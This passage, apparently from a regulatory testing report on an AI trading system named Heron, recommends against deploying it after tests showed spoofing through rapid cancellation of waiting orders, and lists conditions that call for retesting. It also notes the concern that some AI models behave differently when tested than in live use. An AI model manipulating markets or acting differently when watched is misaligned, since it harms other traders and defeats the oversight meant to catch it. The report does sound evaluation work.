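The firm shouldn't deploy this version. It could retrain Heron, or stop it from cancelling waiting orders within a few seconds, and then repeat all four tests. The restriction might remove the spoofing but make Heron trade less efficiently, or lead to a different kind of manipulation if the firm retrains it.

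If a later version passes, the report would require a retest in any of these cases:

- The firm retrains Heron, changes its limits or data feeds, or uses it for another stock.
- Its average order size moves more than 10% from that of the tested version.
- Its live orders differ from those of the sandboxed copy, given the same inputs, by more than the copy's usual variation.
- A competitor starts using Heron.
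- Traders who react to waiting orders become more common than in the test market.

ESMA's examples of material changes all concern the firm's own systems and trading, so a firm that followed only those examples could miss the last two. The comparison with live orders also addresses the concern in Breeden's speech that some AI models behave differently in testing and in real use.
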